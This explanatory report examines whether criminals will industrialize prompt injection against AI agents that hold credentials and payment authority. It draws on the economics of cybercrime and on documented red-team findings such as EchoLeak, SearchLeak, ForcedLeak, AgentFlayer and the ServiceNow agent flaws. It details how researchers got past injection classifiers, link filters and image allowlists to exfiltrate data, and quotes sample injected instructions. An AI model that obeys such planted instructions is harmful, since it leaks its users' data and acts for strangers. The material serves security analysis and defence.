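# AI Agents with Credentials, Payment Authority and Autonomy as Targets for Criminals

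## What agents are trusted with, and why that might attract criminals

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a person or a company. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can open a mailbox, search a company's files, change software or pay a bill. It needs permission for each of these, which its owner grants with the same kinds of passwords, keys and access rights that other programs use.

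Agents are vulnerable in a way that most programs are not, because the text they read can change what they do. A criminal can sometimes misuse an agent by sending an email or publishing a web page with instructions in it and waiting for the agent to read them, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and researchers have shown many times that it works. Whether criminals will adopt it on a large scale depends at least as much on money as on technology.

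### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email on its own. The ordinary software around it, known as the harness, usually holds the credentials and operates the tools.

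The loop starts when the harness gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for instance to fetch the newest messages. The harness runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats with the longer input until the model produces an answer or reaches some other stopping point.

Willison (2025) noted in October that OpenAI has used a looser definition of an agent, as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. This definition omits the tools, which are what a thief would want.

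### Why text can steer an agent

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the messages the harness has fetched all reach the model as one stream of text. Willison (2025) explained in a note on an attack against Microsoft's office assistant that models cannot reliably identify the source of each part.

A user might ask an assistant that can read, send and delete mail to summarize the morning's messages. One of the messages the harness fetches is from a stranger, and it tells the assistant that the user wants all password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives almost exactly this message as an illustration. If the model acts on it, the user still receives a summary, but the harness also forwards the reset emails, using permissions the user did grant. The stranger may then be able to use the reset links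 to get into the user's other accounts.

The model may also not act on the message, because the same text does not always produce the same output and developers train models not to follow such instructions.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker can plant the text in a web page or code repository and wait for an agent to read it, or send it directly by email. Greshake and colleagues also remarked that the method takes less skill and money than other attacks on machine learning systems, which could give attackers an economic reason to use it. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, whereas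 in jailbreaking the user coaxes a model into producing something its maker forbids.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Developers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, and the attack is now rare. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same fix may never exist for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no separate channel for commands. If a candidate hides the words "approve this CV" in a CV, recruitment software built on a model may approve it. Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to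 succeed but does not rule them out.

### What an agent may do in its owner's name

Delegated authority means everything an agent may do in its owner's name: read data, use credentials, change systems and spend money. People delegated authority to software long before agents existed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes a common method for giving an outside application limited access to an account with the owner's approval. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft revision from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to collect her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, so she doesn't have to share her password with the service.

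An access token is a string of characters that represents permission. It has a limited scope, such as reading mail but not sending it, and lasts for a certain time, as the IETF's 2020 draft specifies. Many are "bearer" tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes as usable by anyone who possesses them. A criminal can therefore profit from an agent's token either by getting the agent to reveal it or by getting the agent to use it for him.

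Scopes help less in the second case because they can't limit an email assistant to sending only what the user would want sent. To answer mail, the assistant needs permission to read and send it, and those two permissions are enough to forward the password resets.

Some agents work through a browser where the user is already signed in. A website treats everything done in that session as the user's own action, so the agent may be able to do whatever the user can. The trade publication Security Informed reports that a white paper from the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards group for online identity, lists agents that control browsers among its open problems because they bypass standard security checks. The white paper proposes giving each agent its own credential to prove that it is authorized to act for a named person. At present, according to the summary in Security Boulevard's *Beyond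 Chatbots* (2025), systems cannot tell the user's actions from the agent's. A separate credential would make a theft much easier to investigate, but it would not by itself prevent one, since the agent in the mail example is acting under its user's authority when it forwards the messages.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which the customer had no right to change. Because the file was in the compiler's directory, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and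 being unable to keep them separate. He proposed that customers supply the permission to write to a file along with its name.

That remedy suits a compiler, where it is clear which input is a file name. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because anything they read may work as an instruction. He advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also passes on the rule that an agent handling text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the assistant could still summarize the stranger's email, but it could not forward anything while doing so. The rule would also break many of the products people want from agents.

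Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of danger, the theft of data. An agent fails it if it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

The mail assistant has all three. So did a connector for GitHub, the site where developers store code. The connector could read public reports that anyone may file, open private repositories and publish changes. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The test misses agents that can do harm without sending data out, such as one that can pay a bill or delete a server.

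### The argument that criminals will follow

The case for expecting a crime wave has four premises.

1. Criminals choose the attack with the best expected return.
2. Agents read text that strangers can write.
3. Thieves can turn the authority that agents hold into money.
4. Enough similar agents exist for criminals to reuse one attack on many of them.

Therefore, as agents spread, criminals will run injection as a routine business. Each premise could be false, and the later sections test them in turn.

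**Expected return.** Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, written at Microsoft Research when the internet had about two billion users, states the minimum condition for crime that pays:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks, and C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Many workable attacks fail this condition. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of users' dogs. This may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

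However, the premise requires injection to pay better than phishing and the other frauds that criminals already know how to run, not just to make a profit. The premise would be false if injection clearly paid better for years and criminals still left it alone. This is plausible, because criminals may well wait until somebody else has built the tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, write that new classes of attack rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts what researchers, companies and governments have developed. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, who analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship in *Silicon den*, point out in their summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a gang cannot raise venture capital and has to pay for new products out of its profits.

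**Strangers' text.** This premise fails if companies keep outside text away from agents with real powers, or if models become so resistant that injections almost never work. Willison dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. He is right about a determined attacker with one valuable target. But if an attacker mails the same text to a million people, a filter that really stopped 95% of attacks would cut their income to a twentieth without reducing their costs, which could make the scheme unprofitable.

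Laboratory success rates may not predict how often criminals would succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that a criminal who writes to strangers lacks.

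**Turning authority into money.** Herley warns that criminals who gain access can't always turn it into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen sum and send it on by an irreversible route. The supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits how much thieves can steal. Herley also cites a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

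An attacker can sometimes control far more of an agent's money than they can keep. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers gave trading agents $10,000 each, plus $10,000 of credit, and fed them planted news as they traded six stocks at historical prices. One false item, which cost less than a cent to generate, led an agent to make about $16,000 of trades. The researchers estimated that an attacker could make about $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders. If most of what agents can do gave criminals this much control but so little profit, the premise that agents are attractive targets would be false.

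Stealing ten dollars from an agent is still worthwhile if reaching it costs only a cent, which is possible when one attack can be reused against thousands of agents that read the same news feed. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls an attack scalable when its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. It contrasts scalable attacks with targeted ones, which require effort for each victim and so need victims of above-average value.

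Prompt injection looks scalable because text is easy to copy. It would not scale if agents were too few, or if each company's agent had different tools and needed its own wording. Attackers would then have to choose their targets, which is hard when good ones are rare. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find visible signs that are 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. Whether there are enough suitable agents can be measured by the share of recipients an attack must succeed against for a campaign to break even.

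Vulnerable technology does not always attract criminals, even after years of warnings. Security researchers had warned for nearly a decade about industrial controllers connected to the internet, many of which accept commands without a password. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 of these devices for four years. Their number grew, and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update. Yet evidence from 120 decoy devices and 70 million posts on underground forums showed that criminals had little skill or interest in the field. The researchers point to the variety of the devices, their limited computing power and the high cost of getting started, though they consider this explanation incomplete. They also warn that the situation can change quickly. After the creator of Mirai, malware that hijacked routers and webcams in 2016,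 published its source code, people who could never have written it began to build their own botnets.

### What would count as an industrialized campaign

In an industrialized campaign, criminals send the same attack to many targets, using reusable tools, a division of labour and a routine way to cash out (turn stolen access, data or goods into money they can keep). A researcher's demonstration does not qualify, nor does a single break-in at a carefully chosen company, however costly.

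The definition is based on how other online crime has developed. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a shift from selling hacking tools to renting out services, whose customers need no technical skill. Full-time providers maintain the servers, answer complaints and launder the proceeds. According to Dodson and colleagues, one such service, Webstresser, carried out more than 400,000 attacks on websites and other online targets for its customers in the six months before police closed it in April 2018. Injection would have reached this stage if someone who could not write a working injection could rent one, aim it at a list of addresses and collect a share of the money.

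Evidence of criminal interest or attempted attacks is often mistaken for proof of profitable crime. Interest means that criminals discuss attacks on agents or advertise tools for them, and a forum post is evidence of this only. An attempt means that someone has placed hostile instructions where another person's agent may read them. Such attempts are already visible on the open web, and a hidden instruction on a web page proves an attempt even if no agent ever obeyed it. Profitable crime means that the attackers kept more money than they spent. To show this, investigators need to trace losses or payments, and victims may not know that an agent was involved.

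Attacks on agents are also different from crimes committed with the help of AI. Hughes and colleagues studied the latter, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million underground forum posts and chat messages. They found little disruption from generative AI so far, except in areas already heavily automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams. Their result suggests that the underground is slow to change its methods, but it does not measure how often criminals attack other people's agents.

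## Office copilots and business agents that can read company data

An office copilot is an AI assistant built into a company's email, documents or sales software. It answers an employee's questions using the data that the employee is allowed to read. An accountant might ask what a supplier agreed to charge and get an answer drawn from an email thread, a contract and meeting minutes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, is a widely sold example.

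The copilots in this section act only when someone prompts them, and they can read far more than they can change. A criminal who takes control of one gets information rather than money, and must then find a way to profit from it.

### How a copilot finds its answers

A language model has not seen a company's private files in training, and the files are far too many to include with every question. Copilots therefore search for relevant passages first and give only those to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's product, explain that the passages become part of the model's prompt and so influence what it writes. A typical system works in this order:

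1. Software breaks the company's emails, files and chats into passages and stores them in a searchable index, together with a record of who may open each one.
2. When an employee asks a question, the copilot searches the index for passages on the same subject and leaves out any that this employee could not open.
3. The copilot puts the best matches into the model's context (the text it receives as input), next to the question, and the model writes an answer.

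Suppose an employee asks a copilot when a project is due. The search may find two internal documents and an email from a stranger who mentions the project. The permission check correctly allows the email because it is in the employee's inbox, and the check covers only who may read a passage, regardless of who wrote it. The stranger's text and the confidential documents then become part of the same input, which makes an indirect injection possible.

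Copilots also expose mistakes in file permissions. An HR employee might save a salary spreadsheet in a folder the whole company can open, because that is the quickest way to share it with one manager. Nobody else opens it for years because nobody else knows it is there. A copilot searches everything its user is allowed to open, so asking it what colleagues earn could bring up the spreadsheet without breaking any access rule. The security company Varonis, in *SearchLeak* (2026), mentions salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans among the files that Microsoft's copilot may have indexed.

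Oversharing helps an outside attacker because a junior employee's copilot may lead to another department's secrets, so the attacker does not have to reach the finance director. This makes the average victim more valuable, which helps criminals who attack many people indiscriminately.

According to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*, the software company AvePoint warned in July 2026 that agents can bypass the confidentiality labels and data-loss controls that apply to the documents they use.

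### EchoLeak: stealing data with one email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. They named the attack EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account. The attacker is an outsider with no access to the company's systems, and the victim is an employee who occasionally asks Copilot about their work. Aim Labs' researchers had to get past each of several defences Microsoft had set up.

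The researchers began with an email worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to spot messages containing instructions for Copilot, but the classifier let the email pass. They also wrote in the email that the answer should not mention it, so that the employee would not find out where the strange result came from.

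The email had no effect until the employee later asked Copilot a question. The search then retrieved the email along with internal material, and both went into the model's context. The model followed the email's instructions to collect the most sensitive details in that context.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so to get the details out of the company, the researchers had it write a link whose web address contained the stolen text. Opening the link sends the text to whoever runs the server at that address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only the most common way of writing them. The researchers used another.

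Programs usually load images automatically, without the click that a link needs. The researchers therefore had Copilot produce an image whose address contained the stolen text, so that displaying the answer would send the data.

The one remaining defence was a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The researchers' server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it was. The researchers routed the image request through this service, which contacted their server and sent it the data.

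Security specialists call this a zero-click attack, which slightly overstates how easy it is. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, but must ask Copilot a question that causes its search to select the attacker's email. The attacker cannot choose what the employee asks or when. If a criminal sent the same email to a million people, many would have no copilot, others would seldom use it, and some would only ask about unrelated matters.

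Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before Aim Labs published it on 11 June. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit only in the sense that the researchers attacked a commercial product. A repair on the maker's servers protects every customer at once, which limits how long a criminal can profit from a flaw. But a criminal who had found this one could have used it during the roughly four months between Aim Labs' private report and the full fix.

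Blocking one way for data to leave does not fix the underlying weakness. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input. They also mention reports that Microsoft gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Both measures reduce the danger, but with the second, Copilot may miss relevant information. For example, an assistant that ignored every customer email would be of little help to a salesperson.

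### Reprompt, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak

Varonis found another way to give Copilot instructions. A link to Copilot can contain a question, which Copilot treats as if the person who opened the link had typed it. In *Reprompt*, Varonis describes using this against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first attempt at a web request, so the researchers told it to do everything twice. Their server then sent further instructions, each building on Copilot's previous answer, and the exchange continued even after the user closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

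In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, which used the same kind of link against the search function of the business version. Microsoft's safeguard turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already loaded the image that carried the data. The image request went through Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites and would fetch an address supplied by an attacker. EchoLeak had used Teams in much the same way a year earlier.

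With SearchLeak, the attacker writes the question and doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask something suitable, but must persuade someone to click a link, as in ordinary phishing. Varonis points out that the link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, which email filters are unlikely to block. That would be an advantage over the usual phishing link.

ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The security company Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack relied on Web-to-Lead, a feature that copies entries from a public web form into the sales database. An attacker could type instructions into the form and wait for an employee to have the agent process the entry (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). To fix the flaw, Salesforce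 limited the web addresses to which agents could send output and secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*).

The data that attackers could reach depended on the product. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists the sales records that ForcedLeak put at risk. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, a digest of security news, repeats reports that nobody had seen criminals use SearchLeak.

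| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Data in reach | Use by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | Emails and files the employee could open | Microsoft had no evidence of any |
| Reprompt | Click a link | Name, location, past conversations, files opened that day | Varonis mentions none |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Emails, security codes, calendar, company files | None seen, according to ThreatCluster |
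| ForcedLeak | Have the agent process a form entry | Customers' email addresses, sales pipeline, past records | Unclear |

Victims would be unlikely to notice these thefts. An EchoLeak victim would see at most a broken image, and Varonis says that monitoring software on the user's computer would not catch Reprompt. The lack of customer reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence because the data would have passed through its servers, though the company also has an interest in reassuring its customers.

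Severity ratings do not indicate how much a criminal could earn from a flaw. ForcedLeak scored 9.4 on the security industry's ten-point scale. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but, as ThreatCluster notes, gave it only 6.5 on the same scale, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. The scores reflect how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage it could do to a system, but not how many people use the product or how much the stolen data would sell for.

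### How many employees use one

Microsoft sells Copilot as an addition to its office subscriptions and charges for each employee, or "seat". Paid seats matter most here because only the paid version searches an employee's emails, meetings and files, according to a table in Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot adoption is under 4.5% after 3 years* (2026). Business customers also get a free version, Copilot Chat, but it can use only the work files that someone uploads to it. The free version is much more common. Its business users outnumber paid seats several times over, according to a company statement reported by Foley (2026), a journalist who specializes in Microsoft.

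Paid seats have grown quickly in 2026:

- In January Microsoft gave its first figure, 15 million seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3.3%.
- In April the number passed 20 million, as reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense users..."*
- In July it passed 30 million, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). This is about 6.7% of the same 450 million.

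In October Microsoft gave growth rates but no new totals. According to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), daily users rose by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year.

It is harder to find out how many people with a paid Copilot seat use it. Press reports from the summer of 2026 put weekly use at 20% to 30% of paid seats but disagree about the source of the figure. IDM attributes it to a leaked memo by Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* credits unnamed surveys of companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, which relies on the news site The Information, summarizes the memo without giving the figure.

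Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that Copilot had reached the same level of weekly usage as Outlook. If he meant the share of seat holders who open it each week, his claim is hard to reconcile with the 20% to 30% figure, since most office workers surely open their email every week. He may have meant how often active users open it, and then both could be true. The 20% to 30% figure is best treated as a rough estimate of uncertain origin.

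In July 2026, about 67 of every 1,000 Microsoft 365 business users had a paid Copilot seat. If 20% to 30% of those seats were in weekly use, between 13 and 20 of the 1,000 users used Copilot in a given week. An attack like EchoLeak could work only on those 13 to 20 users, and only if the email got through and Copilot's search selected it.

An attacker does not have to choose targets at random, though. Seats are concentrated in companies that buy them in bulk, and Millward reports that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew more than eightfold in a year. Microsoft also publicly names some of its large customers, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento* reproduces its list of nine in Italy, which includes banks and a payments company. A published list is the kind of visible sign that Herley's targeted attacker needs. But large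 companies, especially banks, probably have better defences than most.

Other business agents are numerous but harder to assess. According to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, Agent 365, which Microsoft's customers use to manage their agents, covered more than 50 million agents in October 2026, 30% more than a quarter earlier. That total does not show how many of them can read data worth stealing.

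### What stolen company data is worth

Thieves who use a read-only copilot to steal company data would still have to turn that data into money. Varonis lists the data SearchLeak exposed but does not estimate how much a thief could have earned from it. Several schemes are plausible, and some take much more work than others.

Security codes and password-reset links are the stolen data that need the least interpretation. Software could recognize and use a stolen code without a human reading it, which would suit a mass campaign. With SearchLeak, an attacker could have Copilot search for emails that contain these codes and links. Varonis illustrates the theft with an email whose subject line contains a security code.

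Timing is difficult because codes usually expire within minutes. The thief must know which service the victim uses, have already started the login or reset, and get the victim to click at the right moment. EchoLeak would be a poor tool for this because it delivers nothing until the employee happens to ask a question. A thief who gets into the account still has to find something in it to sell or transfer.

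In invoice fraud, a thief learns from a company's correspondence that it is about to pay a supplier, then writes to the company in the supplier's name and gives new bank details. A single question to a copilot could give him the supplier, the amount and the date. He would still have to write a convincing message, answer any queries and have a bank account ready to receive the money, so he would still face the shortage of money mules that Herley described. A stolen mailbox password would be more useful to him, because he could read the same correspondence and also reply from the victim's own address.

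A thief can also threaten to publish stolen data unless the victim pays. This works best with a lot of data or a secret that would do serious damage. EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out inside a web address, which in practice can often hold only a few thousand characters, and sending more required another question or click. Reprompt did not have this limit because the attackers' server could keep sending requests. A few sentences about a planned acquisition might be enough for extortion, but few employees have access to such sensitive information, even at companies that share files too widely.

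The thief could avoid this work by selling the data, but the buyer would then have to do it and so would presumably pay less. Customer lists, like those ForcedLeak exposed, are easy to sort and useful for spam or phishing. They are also easy to get, so they are probably cheap.

All these schemes except the theft of codes require someone to decide which data is worth pursuing. Suppose a campaign collects a fragment of data from each of 1,000 employees, and a criminal needs five minutes to judge each fragment. The criminal would have to read for about 83 hours before any fraud begins, and most of the fragments will be about routine business. Each additional victim adds to this work, so profiting from an attack may take a lot of labor even if sending it to more people costs almost nothing.

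Software can do some of the sorting, and the victim's own copilot is well suited to it. The EchoLeak email had Copilot pick out the sensitive details. Varonis explains that in Reprompt, the attackers' server could detect a victim's industry and tailor its next questions to it. Criminals also have their own tools, such as Dolphin X, which Varonis describes as a program that steals data from hundreds of Windows applications and includes an AI profiler to help attackers pick out promising victims. Sorting is therefore less of an obstacle than when people had to read everything.

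Dolphin X targets web browsers and cryptocurrency wallets, which can lead a thief to money much more directly than meeting minutes can. A criminal who can already infect computers with such a program has little reason to switch to prompt injection against a copilot that can only read data. Copilots look more useful to a criminal who has already picked a company, knows what to ask for and can spend days exploiting the answer.

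## Agents that act on incoming messages with no user present

An event-triggered agent starts work without being asked when, for example, an email arrives or a customer submits a form. Companies use these agents to sort requests, look up accounts and answer routine questions. New reports on GitHub can also start coding agents.

An agent that deals with customers has to read messages from strangers, and it often has permission to act on them. A company can stop a copilot from reading outside email and still get some use out of it.

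### How one run works

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built to handle customer requests. McKinsey used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents by writing instructions in plain English. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, then built a simplified copy to attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains how the copy handles a request:

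1. A customer writes to the company's customer-service address.
2. A rule starts the agent whenever a new email reaches that inbox.
3. The agent reads the email and works out which customer account it concerns.
4. It looks up the employee responsible for that account in a file, and fetches the customer's records from the company's Salesforce database.
5. It emails that employee a description of the request, with the background needed to answer it.

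No employee is involved before the last step. To do this job, the agent needs permission to read the file, fetch customer records and send email. Its email tool could send messages to any address, although the job only required emailing colleagues.

### What the attacker gains

The EchoLeak email had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a related question. An event-triggered agent that processes incoming email reads the attacker's message within seconds, so the attacker can choose when the attack happens, for instance on a weekend, when fewer people are likely to notice something odd.

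If the first email fails, the attacker can send another. Suppose an injection works one time in 20. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. The filter is therefore much weaker against someone who keeps writing to one inbox than against a mass mailing. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one wording will probably block it again. The attacker has to keep changing the wording, and 50 strange emails to the same address may attract attention.

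The agent can also send the stolen data itself. The EchoLeak attack had to hide stolen text in the address of an image, which could hold only a little. Zenity estimates that one email from its agent could carry about 100 rows of a file, so copying a list of 10,000 customers would take about 100 emails.

Replies also help attackers find targets. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a person or an agent reads a company's inbox, but they could send the same test message to many public addresses and see which ones answer. This would take little effort and give them the visible signs that Herley's targeted attacker lacks. In a 2025 press release, Zenity Labs said it had found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents "in the wild" that could reveal their internal tools. Revealing tools is much less serious than handing over customer records, so not all 3,000 would be worth robbing.

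### Four emails to a customer-service agent

Zenity's researchers took the role of an outsider who knew only the agent's email address. In their first email they asked for the names of the agent's files, and it sent them a list. It answered a second email with a list of its tools. In the third they asked for the contents of the file that matched employees to accounts, and in the fourth for the records in Salesforce. The agent replied with dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

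Zenity Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid the researchers $8,000. The researchers' tests suggest the fix is mainly a classifier that recognizes injections, the kind of defence that the EchoLeak email got past. Their original emails no longer work, but they expect other wordings to work.

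Zenity sells protection for agents like these, so it benefits from alarming results. It also attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent, and the original may have had safeguards that the copy lacked. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence, since Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate. The commentator at Office 365 for IT Pros called the report "sobering reading", despite admitting to an instinctive suspicion of reports by security researchers.

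Web forms can trigger agents, as email can. In November 2025 the security company Capsule told Microsoft that instructions typed into a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company sites and files, could make a Copilot Studio agent leak data. Microsoft issued a patch in January 2026, but Claw Times reported that Capsule found it did not fully stop data from leaking. Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, the platform affected by ForcedLeak. CSO Online (2026) reported in April that customer records and other personal data were at risk.

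The stolen records in these cases would be as hard to turn into money as those from a copilot. Agents that can change records are more useful to a thief. Zenity also attacked Einstein, another Salesforce assistant, which companies use for tasks such as updating contact details. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how the researchers planted records in the customer database to redirect a company's customer correspondence to addresses they controlled. A thief could reply to those customers, perhaps with new bank details for the next payment, and so commit the invoice fraud that a read-only copilot can only help to prepare.

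Tenable, another security company, reports that a simple injection led its Copilot Studio test agent to disclose several customers' records and enable financial fraud. Both companies attacked systems they had set up for the purpose, so their tests show what a thief could do but not how often such attacks would work on real companies.

### Support tickets that wait for an employee

Some well-known demonstrations from 2025 resemble Zenity's, but in these an employee has to start the agent. One involved Supabase, which provides databases for apps. The security firm General Analysis imagined a developer who asks an AI coding program to list the latest support tickets. The program connects to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and tools. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this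 connection used a role that bypasses the rules on which rows each user may see.

In the demonstration, a customer had written instructions into a ticket. The developer's agent, which had access to sensitive tables, followed the instructions, read secret tokens from a private table and posted the tokens in the ticket, where the customer could see them. As the security vendor Pomerium points out, the company's support staff had no access to sensitive tables, so they could not have made this mistake by hand.

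Supabase replied in September that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that the company had marked database results with warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents to live customer data. It also concedes that many of its users build and run their products alone, without a security team or a separate test database.

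*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack by the security company Cato Networks on Jira Service Management, an Atlassian product that outsiders use to send companies support requests. The researchers submitted a ticket as an outsider. When a support engineer processed it with an AI model connected through MCP, the model used the engineer's permissions to copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The researchers noted that an ordinary web search turns up many companies' support portals, and they regard the problem as a general pattern rather than one vendor's mistake. Atlassian warns its customers that letting agents act through MCP carries inherent risks, including prompt injection.

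In both cases the attacker has to wait, but probably not for long, because support staff are supposed to deal with every ticket. If the company later automates that step, the attack no longer needs an employee and becomes fully event-triggered.

### ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage IT support and other internal requests. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, found that ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another. By default, agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel formed a team, often without the company's knowledge.

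Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. He wrote instructions in a ticket as that user, then, as an administrator, asked an agent to categorize it. That agent could only read and summarize tickets, so it called on a more powerful one, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started them, regardless of who had written the ticket. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an ordinary user administrator rights.

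ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI and told The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". That may be more worrying than a bug, because customers who never check the settings remain exposed.

In October 2025 Costello reported a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-12420, which did not depend on injection. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could give orders to ServiceNow's agents as that employee, without a password. AppOmni describes how Costello posed as an administrator and had an agent create a new account with full control of the system. Every customer with the affected software had the same weakness and the same powerful agent, supplied by ServiceNow. A criminal could therefore have reused the attack in an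 industrialized campaign with few changes. Nearly half of AppOmni's customers among the 100 largest US companies used the products involved.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the agent. According to CyberScoop, the company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before then.

### Personal agents that are always on

Some people now have a personal agent, such as OpenClaw, Manus or OpenAI's "dots", that keeps working while they do other things. A journalist at Android Authority set up OpenClaw to check a Gmail account every five minutes and summarize unread mail. A timer starts this agent rather than an incoming email, but that makes little difference to an attacker, because the agent soon reads a stranger's message with nobody watching.

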